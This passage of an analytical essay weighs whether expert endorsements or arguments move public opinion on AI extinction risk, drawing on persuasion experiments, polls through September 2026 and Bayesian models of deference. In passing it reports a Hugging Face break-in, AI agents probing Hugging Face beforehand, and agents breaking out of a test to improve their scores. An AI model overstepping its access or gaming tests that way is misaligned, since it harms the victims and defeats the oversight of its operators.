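The charts gave no medical reasons for trusting the vaccines, so this looks like deference. But they also showed that doctors were taking the vaccine themselves, which is more convincing than an opinion alone. The AI company leaders who signed the 2023 statement sent a more confusing signal, because they kept building AI.

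A puzzling result is that two weeks after seeing the charts, people's estimates of the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines were only 5 percentage points higher than the control group's, although the average person had initially underestimated it by 28 points. Many had apparently forgotten the figure or doubted it. Perhaps a minority changed their minds a great deal, or the charts prompted some people to ask their own doctor.

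Other researchers did not find such an effect. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination* (2024) reports studies from December 2021. People who perceived more agreement among scientists were more supportive of vaccination, but there was no evidence that one caused the other. By then, most people had been able to get a vaccine for months, so those who still refused may have been harder to persuade than the Czechs in March.

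### When an endorsement backfires

Endorsements can also put people off. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) report ten experiments with 85,191 Americans during the pandemic. In some, they described a vaccine and varied who had endorsed it, and in others they gave people facts or official guidance. The table shows changes in the share of people who said they were likely to get a vaccine or booster.

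| Message | Date | Participants | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement by Donald Trump | October 2020 | All adults | −9.2 |
| Endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist | October 2020 | All adults | +5.5 |
| Endorsement by Joe Biden | Spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −9.7 |
| Endorsement by Barack Obama | Spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −10.9 |
| Information about a winter surge and boosters | Late 2022 | Vaccinated adults without a booster | More than +8 |

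Trump's endorsement of the vaccine discouraged Democrats but encouraged strong Republicans. Fauci's worked about equally well in both parties. When people read that both men endorsed the vaccine, the negative effect of Trump's name disappeared. The booster information also had similar effects on Republicans and Democrats.

Baxter-King and colleagues conclude that information is safer than endorsement. That is good advice about politicians, but the experiments don't show that information works without experts. The booster text combined arguments with signs of expert endorsement. It opened by reporting that doctors and researchers were warning of another surge, and it cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, on the value of vaccines. The endorsement and booster experiments also involved different people at different stages of the pandemic,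 so the difference between their effects doesn't come from a randomised comparison.

In June 2021, telling people that the CDC recommended a particular mask policy, without giving reasons, raised support for that policy by 6 points, again in both parties.

### Party or policy

The most famous case of a source overriding content comes from research on party politics. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a strict welfare policy. When no party was named, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the policy, they mostly followed their own party, regardless of the policy's content. They also failed to notice the party's influence, which *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* describes as people's "blindness" to the power of group identity.

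Bullock found nearly the opposite in his 2011 experiment on health-care policy, where content mattered more than party. People probably had less need for the party's name because his news article was long, as psychologists' models of persuasion would predict. Both researchers varied the policy itself, not the arguments for it.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand did vary arguments, and their messages worked just as well on people who knew that their party's leader disagreed. The leaders' positions mattered too. Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that people treated the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence and combined them. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data and got the same results. This makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely, but a new experiment could still give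 different results. Participants saw the leaders' positions without the talking points that partisan media usually supply, so party influence may be stronger in ordinary life.

People may trust one messenger more than another but agree with them only slightly more. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2025), Americans rated messengers who gave them information about reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. They trusted a messenger from their own party 1.0 to 1.3 points more, on a scale from 0 to 10, than one from the other party, but their support for the technology rose by only about 0.4 points. A survey showing that the public trusts Hinton more than Altman therefore wouldn't show how much more persuasive Hinton is.

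### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether an AI model could argue people out of conspiracy theories. About 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had a short conversation with a model that tried to change their mind. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This is evidence against the view, held by many psychologists, that facts are useless against conspiracy theories because believers have emotional reasons for holding on to them.

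The model could answer the particular evidence each person gave, which a leaflet can't do. But people might also have been impressed by a machine that seemed neutral and extremely well informed. Researchers later ran two experiments to try to separate these explanations.

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, researchers varied who the 955 participants thought they were talking to. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people knew they were talking to an AI.

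*Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. Most changes made little difference, but the model lost most of its persuasive effect when it had to argue without facts and evidence.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that content can matter more than the apparent source, even for stubborn beliefs. But trust was still needed, because most participants couldn't have checked the model's facts during the conversation, such as the temperature at which steel weakens. An anonymous source that people think is lying would probably be much less persuasive, even if its facts were good.

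The method would suit AI risk well because people have very different objections to the four steps. A chatbot could answer one person's belief that engineers can always switch a system off and another's belief that machines can't have goals. But conspiracy theories often rest on claims that can be disproved, while the argument about extinction depends on forecasts that nobody can check yet. A chatbot would also be an odd source for warnings about AI, since some people would take them as an admission that the chatbot itself is dangerous.

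### What carries over to AI

The climate and vaccine messages could cite near-unanimous agreement among experts, but AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. An accurate equivalent might be that 47% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. This figure might raise concern among people who had assumed that only a few fringe researchers were worried, and lower it among those who thought all the experts were very worried. Researchers should therefore first ask people what they think AI scientists believe, as Bartoš and colleagues did for doctors' views.

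Disagreement itself could also weaken the message. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that even 88% agreement that climate change is a crisis may have been too low to persuade people, because earlier research found that small amounts of visible dissent can undermine a consensus message. If so, people who hear a figure of 47% might feel free to keep their existing beliefs.

Party cues are a poor guide to the effects of expert warnings for a different reason. When a Republican learns that Trump supports a policy, she may think he knows more about it than she does. But she also learns which side her group is on, and she may support the policy out of loyalty or because she expects it to reflect her values. Hinton and Bengio don't lead a party, so their names should have less of this effect and provoke less hostility. We therefore can't infer from Cohen's results how far people would defer to AI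 scientists.

This could change if AI safety becomes a partisan issue. Fauci's endorsement helped in October 2020, but by spring 2021, after Trump had begun attacking him, the estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two groups weren't comparable, because many people who trusted Fauci had already been vaccinated by then. Still, people can probably stop seeing an expert as neutral even if his views haven't changed.

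Doctors also advised people on something they could do that month for their own benefit. That may be why their agreement changed behaviour, while agreement among climate scientists hardly affected support for public action. Experts who warn about AI are asking the public to support policies that others will have to carry out, so their message is more like the climate one.

Explanations may also work differently for AI than for climate change. Physicists agree on how greenhouse gases warm the Earth, so people who understand the explanation have little reason to reject it, while people can understand all four steps of the argument about AI and reasonably reject one. But most people have heard about climate change for decades and already believe in it, and the four steps will be new to many. Hearing the argument for the first time could affect them more than another explanation of global warming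 would.

If an endorsement raised worry about AI only as much as the consensus message raised worry about climate change, the effect would be about 1.3 points on a 0–100 scale. An experiment with 610 people per arm would have about a one-in-seven chance of detecting it. Researchers would need nearly 6,300 people per arm to have the usual 80% chance.

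## Do real warnings from AI scientists and company leaders move the public?

A real warning can reach tens of millions of people, far more than any experiment. But it has no control group, so researchers have to compare polls from before and after. Two good occasions to study are the release of the 2023 statement and September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest and three of the industry's best-known leaders called for slower development.

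### Agreement without much worry in June 2023

Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, just after the statement came out. It estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

That doesn't show that the signatories persuaded anyone. Nobody had asked the question before the statement came out, and the poll didn't compare people who knew who had signed with people who didn't. The statement is also easy to accept, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could still think that reducing it should be a global priority.

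Worry is a better measure, because Elsey and Moss had also asked about it in April. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), they estimate that 68% of adults in June worried at most "a little bit" in daily life about AI's negative effects, compared with 71% in April. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one in April, counting ties as half. With no change, the chance would be 50%.

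If worry follows a bell curve, 52% corresponds to a rise of about 0.07 standard deviations, or 1.8 points on the 0–100 scale from the four-arm example. That is close to the 1.3 points for the climate consensus message in 27 countries. Elsey and Moss add that the true change could be zero or slightly negative.

The small average may partly reflect how few people had heard the news. If the statement had reached only one person in five by then and raised their worry by 9 points, the average would have risen by the same 1.8 points. Worrying about AI from day to day is also different from believing it could cause extinction.

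The April and June answers about extinction can't be compared, although they seem to show a much bigger change. In April, 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, when Elsey and Moss asked for a percentage instead, the median was 15%, the mean 26%, and only 13% said zero. The most common answer was about 1%, which many people would describe as "not at all likely". The June question also covered a longer period, up to 2100.

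### Why some people rejected the statement

Rethink Priorities then asked 1,101 new people whether they agreed with the statement and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
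| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection was to how the statement ranked AI risk, rather than to the idea that AI is dangerous. Many people said AI didn't belong beside nuclear war and pandemics, or that climate change was more urgent. The comparison was supposed to show how serious the risk is, but it also gave readers a claim to reject. People younger than the median age were especially likely to say that other problems mattered more (43%, compared with 28% of older people).

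People who thought AI wasn't a threat yet often judged it by the products they knew. One person couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably. More signatures on a warning would do little to counter this objection, but an incident like the Hugging Face break-in is direct evidence against it.

None of the categories covers distrust of the signatories, although one person said that "these people" watch too many science fiction films. So the disagreement in 2023 seems to have been mostly about the claim itself. But people had been asked to respond to a sentence, which invites comments on the sentence rather than on who signed it. According to the report, people also may not know their real reasons, and the sample wasn't weighted to match the population.

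### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views, according to Hopkins's newsletter article *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026), though one person can account for several views. ABC7 San Francisco's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) highlighted his claim that some developers think AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

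Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed. Hopkins identifies one of them as Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science.

Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed him.

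Most people would have encountered these warnings as endorsement cues, in headlines about who was worried. Coxon, however, hinted at an argument in his post when he said the companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. His resignation was also a different kind of evidence from a signature, because he gave up a job to make his point.

Several polls followed within three weeks, each with a different question:

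| Poll | Dates in September 2026 | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said at least "moderate" |
| CBS News | Published on 18 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| YouGov | 18–21 | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | Published on 30 | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 73% were concerned |

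The Politico figures come from Public First's online survey of 2,064 adults, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The 63% consists of 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% who called the risk "significant" and 26% who called it "moderate". The other figures are from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

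Landymore concludes from the Politico poll that "the public is buying what AI leaders are saying", but we can't tell whether that's true without knowing what the public thought before the leaders spoke.

### What people thought before September

The longest series of answers comes from a question about how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked it eight weeks before the 2023 statement, and YouGov repeated it almost six months after the statement. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 with nearly identical wording, and YouGov (2026) asked the question again in spring 2026.

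| Date | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern was no higher in November 2023 than before the statement, so any effect must have been small, have faded, or have been cancelled out by something else. The share of Americans who were concerned was also the same after three years of warnings by famous scientists as it was at the start.

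Concern then rose by about 9 points between late 2024 and April 2026, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points. That was before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. If concern had kept rising at the same rate, it would have gone up another 3 points by mid-September without any new warning.

YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September are hard to compare. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI could "potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to accept than YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race. YouGov also recorded 18% as not sure, while only 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Excluding those people shrinks the gap from 28 points to about 20, and nobody knows how much of that is due to the wording.

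Quinnipiac did repeat one question, on whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In March, it reported that a growing number of Americans expected more harm. In September, 53% did, little changed from March, even though the break-in and the warnings had both happened in between. People may have become more afraid of a future catastrophe without expecting more harm in their daily lives, but this question can't show whether they did.

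### Why the dates can't isolate the warnings

Even a clear rise between April and September would have several possible causes. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and new details were still coming out when Public First ran its poll. On the day The Express Tribune reported the results, it also ran a story about OpenAI's agents probing Hugging Face two months before the attack. A person who told the pollster that AI might destroy humanity could have been thinking of Coxon, Amodei, the break-in, or all three.

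The causes also affected each other. The break-in probably made journalists more interested in a researcher's resignation, and the resignation gave them a reason to mention the break-in again. Before any of this, Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument, an American magazine, had asked what would make voters care more about the dangers of AI, and worried that it would take a crisis.

Evidence from abroad doesn't help much to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the break-in. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the same week of warnings, but people in Britain had also read about the break-in.

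A survey already running when Coxon posted on 8 September would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare people who answered just before the post with people who answered just after. Both groups would have had about the same time to hear about the break-in. Detecting a rise in concern from 45% to 50% would take about 1,560 people in each group. The groups would also need to be similar in other ways, since people who answer a survey at once may differ from those who need a reminder.

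Interviewing the same people repeatedly would also help. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March and again in June or July. Another round after September could show who had changed their minds and whether they had heard of Coxon. But people who follow AI news would have heard both the warnings and the reasons behind them, so the interviews still wouldn't show whether people were persuaded by the arguments or by trust in whoever gave the warnings.

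### Whom do people believe?

Americans have a low opinion of the people issuing these warnings. Walter and colleagues found that they rated AI scientists below climate scientists. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 24% had some or a lot.

Yet in the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings. Only 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products seem more powerful. If both polls are roughly right, at least a quarter of Americans think the leaders are sincere but don't trust them. These views are compatible, because people can believe a leader fears what he is building and think worse of him for building it.

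The suspicion of marketing matters because it changes how much a warning is worth as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. She also thinks an executive would warn the public 60% of the time if it were, and 20% of the time if it weren't. A warning is then three times as likely if the danger is real, and by Bayes' rule her 10% should rise to 25%. Now suppose she decides that executives like the publicity and would warn 50% of the time even if AI were safe. The same warning should raise her 10% only to about 12%. (All these numbers are invented.)

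By this reasoning, Coxon's resignation should persuade a suspicious reader more than Amodei's essay, because someone who has just left a company has less reason to advertise its products. The pollsters didn't ask about the two separately. Their results also can't show that believing in the leaders' sincerity makes people afraid, since people who were already afraid may find the warnings easier to believe.

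Fear of AI doesn't depend on trusting the executives. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% distrusted AI leaders, so at least 47% must have been concerned and also distrusted the leaders. The poll also found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so at least 60% wanted such standards and distrusted the leaders. Distrust may increase support for rules, since people who don't trust a company have more reason to want somebody else to check its work.

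Attacking a source makes it less persuasive, but perhaps not by much. In a 2026 experiment, labeling an AI model as politically biased cut its persuasive effect by 28%. If a warning that normally raises concern by 6 points were weakened by the same proportion, it would still raise concern by more than 4 points. This is only a rough guide to what happens when politicians call AI scientists biased, because an AI model arguing with someone is very different from a scientist in the news.

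### Liberals became more worried and conservatives didn't

The biggest change since 2023 is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

Much of the rise was probably recent. Liberals made up about 27% of adults in a May 2026 CBS News/YouGov (2026) poll, so a 19-point rise among them would raise the national figure by about 5 points. But in early April 2026, the national figure was 45%, almost the same as three years before. Unless moderates had become much less worried over those three years, many liberals must have changed their minds after early April.

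The timing fits both the break-in and the warnings, but neither explains why conservatives didn't become more concerned. Conservatives lived through the same events, so their concern should also have risen if events alone drove it.

Party cues could explain the difference. President Trump has dismissed the warnings about existential risk, and his supporters may have followed him. But their concern stayed the same, and it should have fallen if they had simply adopted his view. In the Politico poll, 60% of people who voted for him in 2024 still saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The break-in may have raised conservatives' concern while Trump's position lowered it, and if the two effects cancelled out, a poll would show no change.

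Other polls show that the parties had begun to diverge well before the summer of 2026, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the question asked.

| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that some technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov, 31 March – 2 April 2026 | AI's effects on society will be negative | 51% | 41% |
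| Wisconsin, July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The first row is from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their concern fell by 9 points from 2023 to 2025 while Democrats' grew, which left the parties level. In early 2026, YouGov found Democrats more concerned by 9 points, though its question was about technology in general.

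The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) described AI as still a relatively nonpartisan issue, and the responses to its question supported this. But nearly everyone will agree that AI is at least somewhat risky. Democrats and Republicans differ more on how serious the risks are and what to do about them. For example, 58% of Harris voters wanted to pause AI development, compared with 44% of Trump voters. However, Landymore reports that equal shares of both groups thought it "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity.

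The divide began before both the break-in and the September warnings, so neither can have caused it. The likeliest explanation is that politics affected how people took the same news. Liberals may be more willing to believe scientists, and reactions in Engagious' focus groups suggest the same about company leaders. They may also dislike an industry that Trump supports. Or the group of people who call themselves liberal may have changed since 2023, even if few individuals changed their minds.

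In April 2026, YouGov also asked about 15 other possible harms from AI, such as deepfakes, job losses and surveillance. If liberals were responding to warnings about extinction, their concern about extinction should have risen more than their concern about the other harms. If they had turned against AI in general, their concern about all of these harms should have risen together. Repeating the survey and comparing the changes would be a cheap way to help show which happened.

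### When the experts disagree

The public also hears from experts who aren't worried. In the survey of AI researchers reported in November 2026, more than half wanted to slow down or stop, but many didn't. A journalist could accurately write either that most researchers want to slow down or that they are divided, and readers would probably react differently to the two versions.

No experiment seems to have tested this for extinction risk. YouGov's pause question with the critics' reply was too small a test to settle it. The climate research was about small amounts of dissent, whereas AI researchers are far more divided.

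Disagreement among experts can still be a reason for concern. If one doctor thinks a lump is probably harmless and another thinks it may be cancer, the patient has a good reason to get it tested. Suppose half the experts put the chance of extinction at 20% and the other half at 1%. Someone who trusts both groups equally should estimate about 10%, which most people would find alarming. But someone who concludes that the experts are guessing may ignore them all and keep their original estimate.

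People could also mistake a disagreement about policy for one about danger. A researcher may oppose a slowdown because she expects China to keep developing AI, while putting the chance of catastrophe as high as her colleagues do. Readers wouldn't learn this from a headline about experts being split over a pause.

A useful experiment would describe the November survey differently to three groups. One group would read that most researchers want to slow down or stop, and another that researchers are divided. The third would read that researchers are divided and see the main reasons on each side. The third version matters most because trusting experts doesn't help readers much when they don't know which experts to trust, and the reasons give them a way to choose.

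## What do the relative weights say about deference?

Experiments and polls can measure how much people's views change after they hear an endorsement or an argument, but not whether they change too much, because that depends on how good the endorsement or argument is as evidence. A woman who becomes much more worried after seeing Hinton's name may be gullible, or she may have made a sensible judgement about a subject she can't check for herself.

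### What an endorsement and an argument are worth

Suppose she starts with a P(doom) of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She thinks that leading scientists would be three times as likely to endorse the warning if the danger were real. She then reads the four steps, and thinks that the argument for extinction would be twice as likely to look this good if the danger were real. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by these ratios. (All the numbers are invented.)

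| What she takes into account | Odds | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The argument | 2 to 19 | 10% |
| The endorsement | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Both, if they are independent | 6 to 19 | 24% |

On these numbers, the endorsement should raise her estimate by about 9 percentage points and the argument by about 5. She can therefore respond more strongly to an expert's endorsement than to an argument without making a mistake.

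The ratio of three is open to dispute. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi questions whether an expert's judgement is evidence for a claim at all. If AI scientists are poor at forecasting catastrophes, their endorsement might be 1.2 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, and it should raise her estimate only from 5% to 6%.

The 24% is open to dispute too, because it assumes that the endorsement and the argument are independent. The signatories may have become worried because of the same four steps. In that case she would be counting the argument twice, once when she reads it and again when she learns that scientists found it convincing. The correct formula is:

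new odds = old odds × ratio for the argument × ratio for the endorsement, given that the argument looks this good

The last ratio could be much smaller than three:

| How much likelier the endorsement is if the danger is real, given the argument | P(doom) after both |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 24% |
| 2 times | 17% |
| 1.5 times | 14% |
| Equally likely | 10% |

If she ends up at 14%, where the endorsement alone would have taken her, her own reading of the argument has added nothing. That would be right if the scientists had noticed everything she noticed and judged it better. If she ends up at 10%, their endorsement has added nothing. That would be right if she judged the argument as well as the scientists did and they had nothing else to go on, but then their endorsement couldn't have been better evidence than the argument, and she was wrong to give it a ratio of three.

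The 2023 statement contains no reasons, so readers can't tell which ratio is closest to the truth. Some signatories may have had evidence of their own, such as the behaviour of unreleased models, while others may have found the familiar argument persuasive.

### When an argument makes the experts redundant

One piece of evidence *screens off* another if the second adds nothing once you know the first. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, gives the example of a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and usually makes the pavement slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it.

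Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, thinks that a good argument does the same to an expert's opinion. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts form their beliefs by looking at that evidence. Someone who learns only that an expert believes the claim can infer that good arguments for it probably exist. Someone who already has those arguments learns nothing more from the expert's belief:

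P(true | argument and expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

A person who knows only what an expert believes can still learn from the argument. Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenager with a long arrest record who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, a listener should believe the geologist far more readily. If both give equally good technical arguments and their references check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage.

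This works only if the listener can follow every technical step and the speaker has disclosed everything the conclusion rests on. Yudkowsky writes that arguments are "just impressive noises" to a listener who can't follow the steps. He concedes that listeners can never completely stop relying on authority, because a better expert is more likely to know of any opposing evidence, and judging a step may take intuitions that come only from decades of work.

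His readers disagreed about which mistake is more common. One objected that speakers rarely give a full technical case and often present only a small part of what convinced them. Someone replied that people still trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments. Seventeen years later, another reader thought the opposite had become true in American politics. This reader said that popular cranks explain themselves better than most experts do, and that their audiences wrongly believe they can follow all the technical details.

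Most people who read the four steps can't meet Yudkowsky's condition, because the steps are a summary and the claim that nobody will work out how to give AI systems safe goals depends on a large body of technical research. Many of the machine learning experts in Field's survey didn't know the main concepts behind the argument, so an ordinary reader is unlikely to know which objections researchers have already answered. So for most people, the experts' names should still count after they have read the argument, though probably for less than before. Yudkowsky gave global warming as an example of a subject on which people do worse by checking the evidence than by choosing whom to trust.

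### Choosing among experts who disagree

Choosing whom to trust about AI is hard because Hinton and Bengio think the danger is serious and LeCun doesn't. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes five kinds of evidence a layperson can use in such cases. The table applies them to AI.

| Kind of evidence | Example for AI risk | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How the experts argue with each other | Whether Hinton can answer LeCun's objections, and LeCun his | A skilled debater can seem better informed |
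| How many other experts agree | AI Impacts' survey of researchers | Many may have taken their view from the same few people |
| How other experts rate them | Turing Awards and citations | These reward research on neural networks, not forecasting |
| Their interests and biases | Who gains money or influence if people believe them | Experts on both sides may have something to gain |
| Their track record | Earlier predictions about AI | Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction |

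A layperson who listens to a debate between experts may become convinced that the premises are true and support the conclusion, which Goldman calls direct justification. Or she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, and it is a form of trust even though she reached it by listening to arguments.

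Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether they were right. Experts who repeatedly pass such tests earn trust in predictions that nobody can check yet. A prediction of extinction can't be tested this way, because nobody would be left to confirm it, and survival wouldn't show that a 5% estimate was wrong. The best substitute is a record of shorter-term predictions based on the same reasoning. A researcher who predicted that AI agents would break out of a test to improve their scores deserves more trust after the Hugging Face break-in than one who ruled it out.

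As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. A layperson can often find out who pays an expert, but it is much harder to notice a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding.

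Goldman is most sceptical about counting experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds nothing to his word. More generally, a second expert's agreement strengthens the evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false:

P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

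The 2023 statement shows how much independence matters. Suppose each of its 350 original signatures were only 1.1 times as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. If the signatures were independent, a reader would multiply the ratios and get about 300 trillion, which would make the danger practically certain. Nobody should draw that conclusion from 350 weak signals, so the signatures must overlap a great deal as evidence. A reader should also count the experts who declined to sign.

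Experts who start from the same argument can still be partly independent. If Bengio had heard the argument from Hinton, looked for flaws that Hinton had missed and found none, his agreement would be further evidence for it, because he might have found one. Goldman thinks laypeople can often presume some independence of this kind among scientists, who tend to criticise each other's work. But a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group whose members all follow the same leaders.

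In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can be informative if they chose their leader well. If a hundred young researchers who can tell good work from bad all choose to follow Bengio, that is some evidence that he is worth following, even if none of them has checked his claims about extinction.

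Experts can also make their opinions harder to count by taking each other's views into account before they speak. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that people should almost always be guided by the balance of opinion among those who know at least as much as they do, and should give their own conviction no more weight than one such person's. If every expert did this and reported only the result, a survey of them would count the same opinions many times over. *In defence of epistemic modesty* therefore recommends keeping two numbers. An expert might say that the probability looks like 80% to her, but that she believes 60% after allowing for what others think. The 80% is usually more useful to publish. Readers of an expert's P(doom) should want to know which of the two numbers it is.

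A layperson may still choose wrongly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that settling the issue for oneself is "extremely unpromising", but finds that judging the experts' reliability also has limits.

### A strong argument from a doubtful source

Even an argument with no famous name attached depends partly on trust. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to combine the two. The chance of receiving a particular report, if the danger is real, is:

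(chance if the source is reliable × probability that it is reliable) + (chance if it is unreliable × probability that it is unreliable)

The reader calculates the same sum assuming there is no danger, then divides the first sum by the second to get a single ratio for Bayes' rule.

Suppose she reads a leaflet that an honest and competent author would be 100 times as likely to write if the danger were real. If she were sure the author was reliable, her estimate should rise from 5% to 84%. But suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the author is unreliable and would write such a leaflet half the time, whether or not the danger is real. If a reliable author would also write it half the time when the danger is real, the leaflet is only about 2.5 times as likely overall if the danger is real, and her estimate should rise to about 11%. No argument from this author, however strong, could raise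 it above 12%. Hahn and colleagues call this a levelling-out effect.

They tested whether people reason in roughly this way. In one experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one dialogue, about whether a new drug was safe, the speaker cited either one experiment or fifty that had found no side effects, and had read about the evidence either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews@wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the other person should be. Both the source and the amount of evidence affected the ratings, but the source mattered about one and a half times as much. Strong evidence from a good source was more convincing than the two separate effects would suggest.

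In the other experiment, 120 Cardiff University students gave their own opinion of an energy drink before and after reading an argument for it. The argument was strong, weak or very weak, and came from either a consumer watchdog or the same spam address. The source made a significant difference only for the weak argument. The strong argument worked about equally well from both sources, and the very weak one had little effect from either.

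These experiments show that people can be sensitive to both source and content, but they are weaker evidence that people follow Bayes' rule. Hahn and colleagues' account allows a better source to increase or reduce the difference between two arguments, depending on how convincing the arguments already are, so it would have fitted many different results. The second experiment had only 20 people per group, and some of its published test statistics are inconsistent. Recalculating the interaction from the comparisons between the two sources gives a smaller but still statistically significant value.

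Hahn and colleagues also point out that participants may not fully trust the experimenter. In older experiments, people who watched a researcher draw coloured chips from a bag changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule required, which would be reasonable if they suspected a trick. People who read in an online survey that Hinton and Bengio fear extinction may likewise wonder whether they really do. The measured effect would then understate the names' influence, even if these people would defer to Hinton in person.

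### Should an expert's belief replace your own reasons?

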